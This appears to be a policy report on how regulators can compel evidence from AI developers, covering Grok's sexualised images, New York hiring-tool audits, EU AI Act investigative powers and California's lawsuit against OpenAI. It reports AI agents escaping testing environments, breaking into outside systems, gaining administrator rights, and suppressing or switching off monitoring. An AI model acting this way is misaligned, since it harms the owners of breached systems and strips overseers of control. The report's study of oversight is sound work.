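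OpenAI had received a list of things to fix, but the DeepSeek order didn't include one. A list might not have helped, since a ban gives a regulator little leverage over a company that says it doesn't want to be in that market.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X were asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posts its replies on X, so outsiders could count the results. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire".

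Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Three days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its investigation open, and the UK's data protection regulator opened another, according to the law firm CMS's commentary *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

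X had announced a fix ten days after Ofcom's first contact, but this wasn't due to Ofcom alone. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. Ofcom would have needed a court order to make internet providers block the site, or to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw.

Outsiders could also check whether the fix worked. Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when the user said the person hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Outside testing is probably most valuable for such follow-up checks. AISI and OpenAI's own assessors need a developer's help to verify a repair to an internal system, but a reporter with an ordinary account could test X's claim, and test it again after the next update.

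The investigation has been much slower. In mid-October, nine months after opening it, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not reached even a provisional decision. The public images show what Grok produced, but the UK's Online Safety Act is mostly about precautions. Ofcom has to decide, for example, whether X assessed the risk properly, made it easy for users to report illegal images and responded properly to their reports. To judge this, it used its legal powers to obtain information about X's internal processes.

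Those powers also revealed that, in certain circumstances, users who hadn't proved their age could still see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X has since changed its service. Without records showing where to look, an outside tester with a new account might have found the gap in an hour, but only by happening on the right circumstances.

### Hiring tools in New York

Most organisations that use AI didn't build it, and many use it where the public can't see the output. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

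The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a very low one has still complied with it, although the employer may have broken other laws against discrimination.

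In principle, anyone can check online whether employers have published what the law requires. In 2024, a team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University reported that 155 students had searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because an employer without an audit might not use a hiring tool at all.

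The employer may also have decided that its tool isn't covered. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. A company whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV can reasonably claim to be exempt. Only its internal records, and perhaps its recruiters, could show how much the score counted.

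The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

Since the city and the auditors looked at the same companies, most of the gap between their findings probably comes from how carefully each looked. The gap doesn't prove that the city missed 16 violations, because the auditors' cases were only potential violations, and one company can account for several. Even so, a quick check is of little use if it finds one problem where another finds 17.

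The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and about three-quarters didn't reach the right department. A better helpline would only partly solve this, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored their applications, or who else applied.

The city could make quick checks far more useful by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses an automated hiring tool, including one it considers exempt. If an employer reported using a tool, a missing audit would be a clear violation, or at least a reason to ask for records. Employers could lie, but the city could punish a false statement much more easily than a failure to say anything.

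Outsiders have one way to test the decisions themselves, which is to send employers pairs of invented applications that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's name, and count the replies. Researchers have long used this method, which can reveal discrimination but not whether the software or a recruiter was responsible. Detecting a modest difference takes many applications.

### What outputs show and what records show

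The same violation often has a part that outsiders can see and a part that they can't.

| Possible violation | What an outsider can establish | What only the company's records show |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes forbidden images | That it made them, and whether it still does | Whether the company foresaw the risk, and when it knew |
| A service lacks a privacy notice | That the notice is missing | Whether a published notice is true |
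| A service lets children in | That the sign-up page doesn't stop them | How many have used it |
| A company trained a model on data without a legal basis | What basis it claims | What data it used and how it justified this |
| An employer uses a hiring tool without a bias audit | That it hasn't published one | Whether it uses a tool, and how much the score counts |
| A company doesn't report a data leak on time | Little, unless victims come forward | When staff discovered the leak |
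| A developer runs an internal model without its promised monitor | Nothing | Whether the monitor was on |

How quickly a regulator can prove a violation depends partly on how the legislature words the rule. A ban on producing certain images is quick to enforce, because a tester can save an example as evidence. A duty to take reasonable precautions takes longer, because the regulator has to examine the company's documents. Lawmakers shouldn't just replace such duties with bans, since even a careful company's chatbot will occasionally produce something forbidden, and a rule that ignores precautions would treat that company like a reckless one. They could use both, basing temporary restrictions on test results and fines on the company's records.

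A duty to keep records should begin with the first outside test that finds a problem. On 8 January, before Ofcom had opened its formal investigation, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

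## What can the European Commission compel?

The European Commission can order an AI developer to hand over documents. It can also test the developer's models with as much access as an employee has, keep a model off the EU market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, they apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

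The law sets very few deadlines for the Commission, so a case can last as long as officials let it. Officials also have no right to enter a developer's offices to check whether it followed the rules for models, although they do for some products built on those models, which the law treats separately.

### What a developer must do

The European Commission's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market a "provider". According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training material.

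Providers of the most capable models have further duties, because the act treats these models as posing a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. The provider must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

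Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An investigation of an older model could therefore fail because of its timing, as the San Martín mine case did.

The duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to explain how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed it. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, follow it, and send the Commission a report on each model it releases. It also has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. If the Hugging Face break-in counted as a serious breach, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it.

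The code is voluntary, so breaking it isn't an offence in itself. The Commission would have to show that Larkfield, the invented developer that ran a model without its promised monitor, had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The broken promise would be good evidence of that, but Larkfield could argue that it had controlled the risk another way.

### Unreleased models

A bigger problem for the Commission is that the act mostly covers models on the EU market and exempts research and testing before release. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such incidents.

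The Commission's best argument is the wording of Article 55, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's plans who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. However, a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the act) exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if they aren't essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights.

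An agent that breaks into another company's servers is hard to describe as purely internal. Larkfield would have a stronger defence, because its model never went on sale and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody outside the company. If a court accepted that defence, the case would end before anyone examined the logs. The rest of this section assumes that the act applies.

### From complaint to fine

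Under Article 89, companies that build their own products on a model can file a complaint against its provider. The Larkfield engineer works for the provider, so she would have to use the AI Office's anonymous reporting channel instead. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The Commission can also act on its own initiative.

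The first formal step is usually a request for information. *Article 91*, as published online by the European Commission, requires the request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The Commission chooses how long the company has to respond. The company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, and the article gives officials no power to question a particular engineer. This is a serious gap if a manager allowed the violation only by word of mouth.

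If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the panel. In either case, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. Before asking for access, it may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its testing and safeguards.

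The Commission can then ask the provider to correct the problem. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* covers three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties such as documentation
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

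The first item doesn't include Article 55, which is the source of Larkfield's duty to control its agents. Under the second item, the Commission would have to evaluate the model before it could make the company improve its monitoring, even if the company's own records had already proved the violation. Larkfield could avoid this by offering to fix the monitoring, and the Commission could make that offer binding.

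Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product law. These include at least ten working days to comment before an authority imposes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to answer a request or to give access to a model. Before imposing any fine, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and wait for a reply, so even a company that ignores a request has several weeks before it pays anything.

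### Access as deep as an employee's

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detail to the rules on evaluations and fines. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the online copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI (*Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

The Commission's decision must state the kinds of access it wants and the deadline. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a session. It can also ask for every level of access the company gives its own employees. As written, these powers go further than any of the assessors' agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic; even METR's team at Anthropic can't see model architecture.

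The Commission can specify how fast the connection must be and how many requests it must handle, and the provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. These details matter in a short audit. OpenAI chose to raise the limit for its outside researchers, but the Commission could require a high limit from the start.

The regulation also allows the Commission to make a provider turn off any logging that would record how the Commission uses the model, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next version to pass them. But testing can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed. If a model escaped its test environment while the developer's logging was off, it would be harder to reconstruct what happened, so the Commission should at least keep its own full log.

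This deep access to a model lets the Commission find out what Larkfield's model can do and perhaps how its monitor works, but not necessarily what one team did in March. The Commission would have to ask for that team's session logs and computing records in a request for information, and rely on the company to supply all of them.

#### Choosing experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It normally has to publish a call for applicants, but it can draw up a standing list in advance or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Using the panel or an existing list would save weeks in an urgent case.

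When judging experts' independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is a reasonable precaution against the conflicts of interest that critics saw in Anthropic's choice of Accenture, and it doesn't automatically exclude experts who have had such contracts. But METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all have recent agreements with OpenAI, and so few organisations can do this work that a strict reading would leave the Commission with hardly anyone except academics and its own staff.

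#### Defence and secrecy

A provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The answer can't exceed 50 pages, which stops a company from overwhelming officials with argument. Annexes of evidence don't count toward that limit and have no fixed limit of their own, but they must be proportionate.

The provider can also see the evidence against it. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Only outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted file, and they can't show it to their client.

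The Commission can make a company justify each claim that something is a trade secret. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. If officials want to disclose something the company wants kept secret, the company has a week to object, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can therefore overrule a company's redactions, while OpenAI's assessors can only describe the effect of a redaction.

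#### Acting before the investigation ends

The Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show an infringement. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. The regulation sets no minimum time between the first evidence and the order, and no limit on how long the order can last.

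This is the closest EU equivalent of the USMCA customs freeze, but its conditions are stricter. US officials can impose a freeze without showing that anyone is in danger.

The power also looks open to challenge in court. The articles on investigating models don't mention interim measures, and the Commission created the power in a regulation meant to set out the procedure for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that procedural rules can't give the Commission a new power to ban a product. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only settles when it can do so.

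### Can inspectors arrive unannounced?

The European Commission cannot compel a developer to let officials into its premises to investigate a model. Article 92 of the AI Act gives officials access to the model, but neither it nor the implementing regulation includes a right of entry. *Regulating AI Agents* lists unannounced inspections among European authorities' powers, but those inspections come from the EU's law on product safety checks and apply to AI systems rather than models.

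The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets national authorities inspect companies without notice and enter any premises the companies use for business. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office the same powers over two groups of AI systems, which are products, such as chatbots, that use a model. The first group is systems whose provider also developed the model, such as ChatGPT. The second is systems built into very large online platforms or search engines, such as Grok on X. The law exempts some uses, including certain products that already have their own safety rules.

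| Power | Model | AI system under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes |
| Demand access to the technology | Yes, up to employee level | Yes |
| Enter offices without notice | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Question staff on the spot | No | Yes |
| Seal rooms and records | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order the company to keep records | Not expressly | Yes |
| Impose a daily penalty for refusing | No | Yes, up to 5% of average daily turnover |

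If a company refuses to let inspectors in, the AI Office can ask national authorities for help, and they can bring the police. Where national law requires a court's permission, a judge checks that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive, but can't decide whether it is necessary. The AI Office must tell the national authority before the inspection, but doesn't have to tell the company.

These powers cover only premises in the EU. Many American developers have offices in Dublin or Paris, but most of their engineers, and probably the people who made the decisions, work elsewhere. The powers also don't cover Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

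They also enforce only the rules for AI systems, many of which don't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, begin in December 2027 at the earliest. A ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent began on 2 December 2026, so the AI Office could now inspect X's Dublin office over a new violation by Grok. It couldn't use this power to inspect Larkfield's monitoring, which falls under the rules for models. If it inspected Larkfield's chatbot for a genuine reason and found proof that the monitor was missing, it could arguably use that proof, since the law allows officials to use what they find for any purpose of the AI Act. A court would probably object if the chatbot inspection had been a pretext.

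The Commission has carried out surprise inspections before. In December 2025 it spent four days inspecting the Irish offices of Temu, a Chinese online shop, under a different law, on foreign subsidies. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission later accused Temu of failing to hand over information about its IT systems and business records. The accusation came nearly eight months after the inspection, so the Commission can enter a company's offices quickly and still wait a long time for evidence.

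### Larkfield's case in Brussels

Suppose the engineer sends her tip to the AI Office, and the office gives the case high priority. The number of days for each step is an estimate, except for Larkfield's reply to the findings, which takes the legal minimum.

| Step | Limit in law | Days | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office checks the tip | None | 7 | 7 |
| Larkfield answers a request for information | The Commission chooses a deadline | 18 | 25 |
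| AI Office studies the answer | None | 14 | 39 |
| AI Office consults the AI Board; Commission orders access | None | 14 | 53 |
| Experts evaluate the model | None | 30 | 83 |
| Commission opens proceedings and sends preliminary findings | None | 30 | 113 |
| Larkfield replies | At least 21 days | 21 | 134 |
| Commission imposes a fine | Within five years of the end of the violation | 30 | 164 |

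At this pace the case would take about five and a half months, slightly longer than a labour case in which Mexico finds nothing wrong and a panel keeps to the treaty's deadlines. If the reply to the request for information proved the violation, the Commission could skip the evaluation and finish in 120 days. It could then fine Larkfield, but it would have no evaluation to support an order that Larkfield improve its monitoring.

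The Commission could know most of the facts by day 39, not much later than under the 30-day audit in the earlier plan. The slow part is turning those facts into a decision. To finish the whole case within 30 days, officials would have to send preliminary findings by day nine and reach a decision on the day Larkfield replied.

The five-year limit puts no pressure on the Commission to hurry, because every request for information or other formal step restarts it, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. Larkfield can also ask for more time to answer a request. The Commission can agree, but must first consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

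The request itself could put the evidence at risk. It would reveal to Larkfield what officials suspected, and officials have no express power to order the company to preserve a model's logs. If the monitor were still off, they might be able to use interim measures to order Larkfield to switch it on and keep all its records. The regulation doesn't limit these measures to sales bans, which would achieve nothing for a model that Larkfield wasn't selling. If the company had already turned the monitor back on, it would be hard to argue that the matter was urgent.

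### The first four months

By 26 August, 24 days after its new powers began, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the requests on 1 September but wouldn't name the companies.

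Most of the requests seem to have had little to do with the summer's incidents. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the group of more than 30 companies had neither published summaries of their training material nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Separate requests to some of the most advanced developers asked about security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of models after release.

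In September a spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Without these, the right to ask for a model's weights is of limited use, because a developer could reasonably refuse to send its most valuable asset to an office that couldn't protect it. Officials could still test the model on the developer's own computers.

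In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said publicly that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies' incident reports didn't give the Commission a full picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know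 what their own agents are doing.

That is a worrying admission more than three months after the Hugging Face break-in. If the regulator hears about incidents from newspapers, the companies are reporting too little or too late, or the duty to report doesn't cover some of these cases. Virkkunen didn't say which explanation applies. Some of the failures to report may be unintentional, since OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in July.

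*L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, reports that the replies reached Brussels on 24 November. No other outlet gives that date. If it is right, the companies answered the November questions in 18 days, the figure used for Larkfield above.

In early December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. About 100 days after the first requests, the Commission had announced no evaluation, interim measure or fine over the incidents.

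### Not enough inspectors

The AI Office would need more staff to work faster. In December 2025 the Commission told member states that supervising AI systems would take 53 more full-time staff, 15 of whom could move from other work, according to slides in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It estimated that national authorities would need 117 people in total for the same work. The 53 staff wouldn't necessarily speed up an investigation of a model, because they would supervise AI systems.

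A recital in the Digital Omnibus calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise for the AI Office to work "within reasonable timeframes". Recitals aren't binding, and this one leaves funding to the normal budget process. The scientific panel's 60 experts can help with evaluations, but the office's staff still have to read the companies' answers and write findings that will withstand a court challenge.

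### Objections from both sides

Developers objected to the rules well before the Commission could enforce them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main obligations. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta's concern about uncertainty has some basis, since lawyers still disagree about whether the act covers tests of unreleased models. But the code made the act's vague duties more specific, so that concern could also have been a reason to welcome it.

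President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would add to the dispute. The first requests also went to European and Asian companies, which weakens the accusation. Still, the risk of American retaliation gives the Commission a reason to move slowly, and it has no legal deadline to act.

Virkkunen has defended the act, saying it can keep up with the technology because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The record so far is less encouraging about how fast officials can apply those rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have released new models since the summer, while the Commission was still asking which models had been involved.

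There is a good case for some of the delay. The 21 days a company has to reply protect it from a fine based on a mistake, and an authority that misjudges its legal position can have its fine annulled, as the Court of Rome did with Italy's fine against OpenAI. But the reply period takes up only 21 of the 164 days in the Larkfield timeline. Officials control most of the rest and could shorten it without a new law, for example by giving companies a week to supply a standard set of records and by choosing experts before an incident. They would need new legislation to enter a developer's offices, question its engineers, or impose daily penalties when it stalls.

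## What can American authorities compel?

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, 118 days after the company disclosed that its own agents were responsible. The state said it still hadn't received a full list of similar incidents. American authorities can demand documents and testimony, and a court can force a company to comply. But neither Congress nor the states with frontier AI laws have clearly given anyone the power to start a short, compulsory audit of a developer after a tip.

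### California's case against OpenAI

State officials reacted quickly at first. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that by 4 August, two weeks after the disclosure, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had told OpenAI to keep everything related to the break-in. On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, served his own subpoena around the end of that month, and sued about 47 days later.

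A preservation letter can go out in a day. It isn't a court order, but it works because courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence while expecting a lawsuit. The letter in this case covered only the July intrusion, and it arrived four weeks after OpenAI erased the agents' first message board.

California sued OpenAI on two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a whole community.

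According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. In one incident, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. In another, agents gained administrator rights over some of OpenAI's critical systems.

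California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total will depend on how a court counts violations. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state also wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of promising strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,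 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has a point about the other laboratories, since Anthropic is also investigating cases in which its agents broke into outside systems, but their failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI misled the public.

No court has ruled on either claim, and a ruling may be years away. A public nuisance case by a group of California cities and counties against lead paint makers began in 2000 and settled in 2019.

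### What the subpoena produced

California's complaint says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. California also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has dealt with the attorney general's office constructively.

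OpenAI had too much data to search quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of training and testing data with some 7,000 graphics processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and that the search could take months. One day of searching cost more than all the model use OpenAI had given the outside researchers for their six-day inquiry. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

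OpenAI couldn't hand over a complete history before reconstructing it. However, a list of the incidents it already knew about would take only days to compile, and it evidently had some sort of count, because it gave the state a figure of more than 80. If California's description of OpenAI's replies is accurate, the search explains only part of the delay, but the public hasn't seen the replies themselves.

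The announcement of the subpoena gave no deadline for a response. In California, an attorney general dissatisfied with a company's response to an investigative subpoena must ask a court to order compliance. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order. A company that sends a minimal answer on time can therefore gain several weeks before a judge reviews it.

A lawsuit gives the state another way to get evidence. Under California's rules of civil procedure, the state can demand documents ten days after it serves the complaint, and OpenAI normally has 30 days to respond. The state can also question employees under oath and ask to inspect the company's premises, including any "operation" on them. These powers are strong, but OpenAI gets notice and can object, so they are of little use if someone is about to delete a log.

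### Why SB 53 is missing from the claims

Neither claim rests directly on SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The first claim could still allege a breach of SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, but news accounts of the complaint don't mention SB 53.

Although SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the amount California is seeking, the state probably chose not to use it because it deals mainly with catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of that threshold, which consumer law doesn't have. To use SB 53, the state would probably have to show that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework or made a materially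 false statement about catastrophic risk.

A later discovery at OpenAI looks closer to what SB 53 covers. According to the Associated Press's account of the complaint, the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI hasn't published the details needed to tell whether the agents' behaviour met those conditions.

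For the invented case of Larkfield, SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act. A large developer's framework has to explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, and the company has to follow that framework. If Larkfield earns more than $500 million a year and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, it broke California law when a team switched off the promised monitor, even though the model was unreleased and nobody was hurt.

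The attorney general would have trouble proving it, though. SB 53 doesn't provide for inspectors, outside audits or special access to a developer's systems. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But Larkfield would write its own summary, and might not know that one of its teams had switched off a monitor.

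### New York, Illinois and California's auditor bills

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53 because the governor negotiated amendments to align them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
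| Compulsory outside audit | None | None |
| Express power to enter a developer's offices | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's shorter reporting deadline is an improvement, but it wouldn't help with Larkfield. Both states require companies to report dangerous incidents, not every breach of their frameworks, and Larkfield's eleven days without a monitor may not have caused such an incident.

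New York's more useful innovation may be the office it is setting up inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department already sends examiners into banks and knows how to handle confidential records. If New York wanted to add rapid audits, it could extend those practices to AI developers.

Illinois goes further than either state. Its SB 315 requires the annual compliance audits that Tam's overview describes, starting in 2028. These audits don't give the state a way to investigate a tip that arrives between them, although the annual auditor could help an investigator find the records, as an embedded assessor could. Given the results of the Gujarat experiment, the state shouldn't leave the investigation itself to an auditor the company chose and pays.

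Two California bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private organisations that certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and would let people report misconduct by them. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills on AI safeguards by the start of October, but doesn't name them.

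A public register could save a regulator time when it needs an auditor urgently. SB 813's certificates are less clearly useful for rapid audits. They would give companies a reason to accept audits voluntarily, but the certifiers would need to attract developers as clients and might hesitate to withdraw a certificate after a brief run of problems. Neither bill, as introduced, would let the state order an audit of one company on short notice.

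State laws may not last in their present form either. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress could override state laws, and a company that fears an audit would have good reason to lobby for that.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, is investigating several AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that a senior FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. The official said the agency wanted to learn what dangers the companies' technology posed to consumers.

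The FTC's broadest power, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, is to order a company to answer written questions about its business and practices, even when the agency doesn't suspect it of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. The five companies had 45 days to answer, and the FTC published its staff's report in January 2025.

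If the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company that objects usually has 20 days to ask the FTC to cancel or narrow the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it. A company that ignores a 6(b) order owes nothing until 30 days after a notice of default, and then only a few hundred dollars a day, although the FTC can also ask a court to enforce the order.

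The FTC could investigate Larkfield without any AI law, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. Larkfield broke a published promise, but the agency would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. That might be difficult, since few chatbot users have read the developer's safety framework. Business customers who worry about security would make better witnesses. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public raises a similar question.

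Federal courts also limit how widely the FTC can search. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the Supreme Court refused to let the agency go through two tobacco companies' letters on the chance that something would turn up, calling such searches "fishing expeditions". Courts have since become far more willing to enforce agency requests for specific records. A request for one team's logs over eleven days would be much easier to defend than a demand for all of a company's records about its agents.

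### The White House accord and Congress

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, so it gives the government no new power to inspect anyone. CBS News reports that senior executives of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the document, which is described in its own text as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles". The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses the December deadline for hiring an outside auditor.

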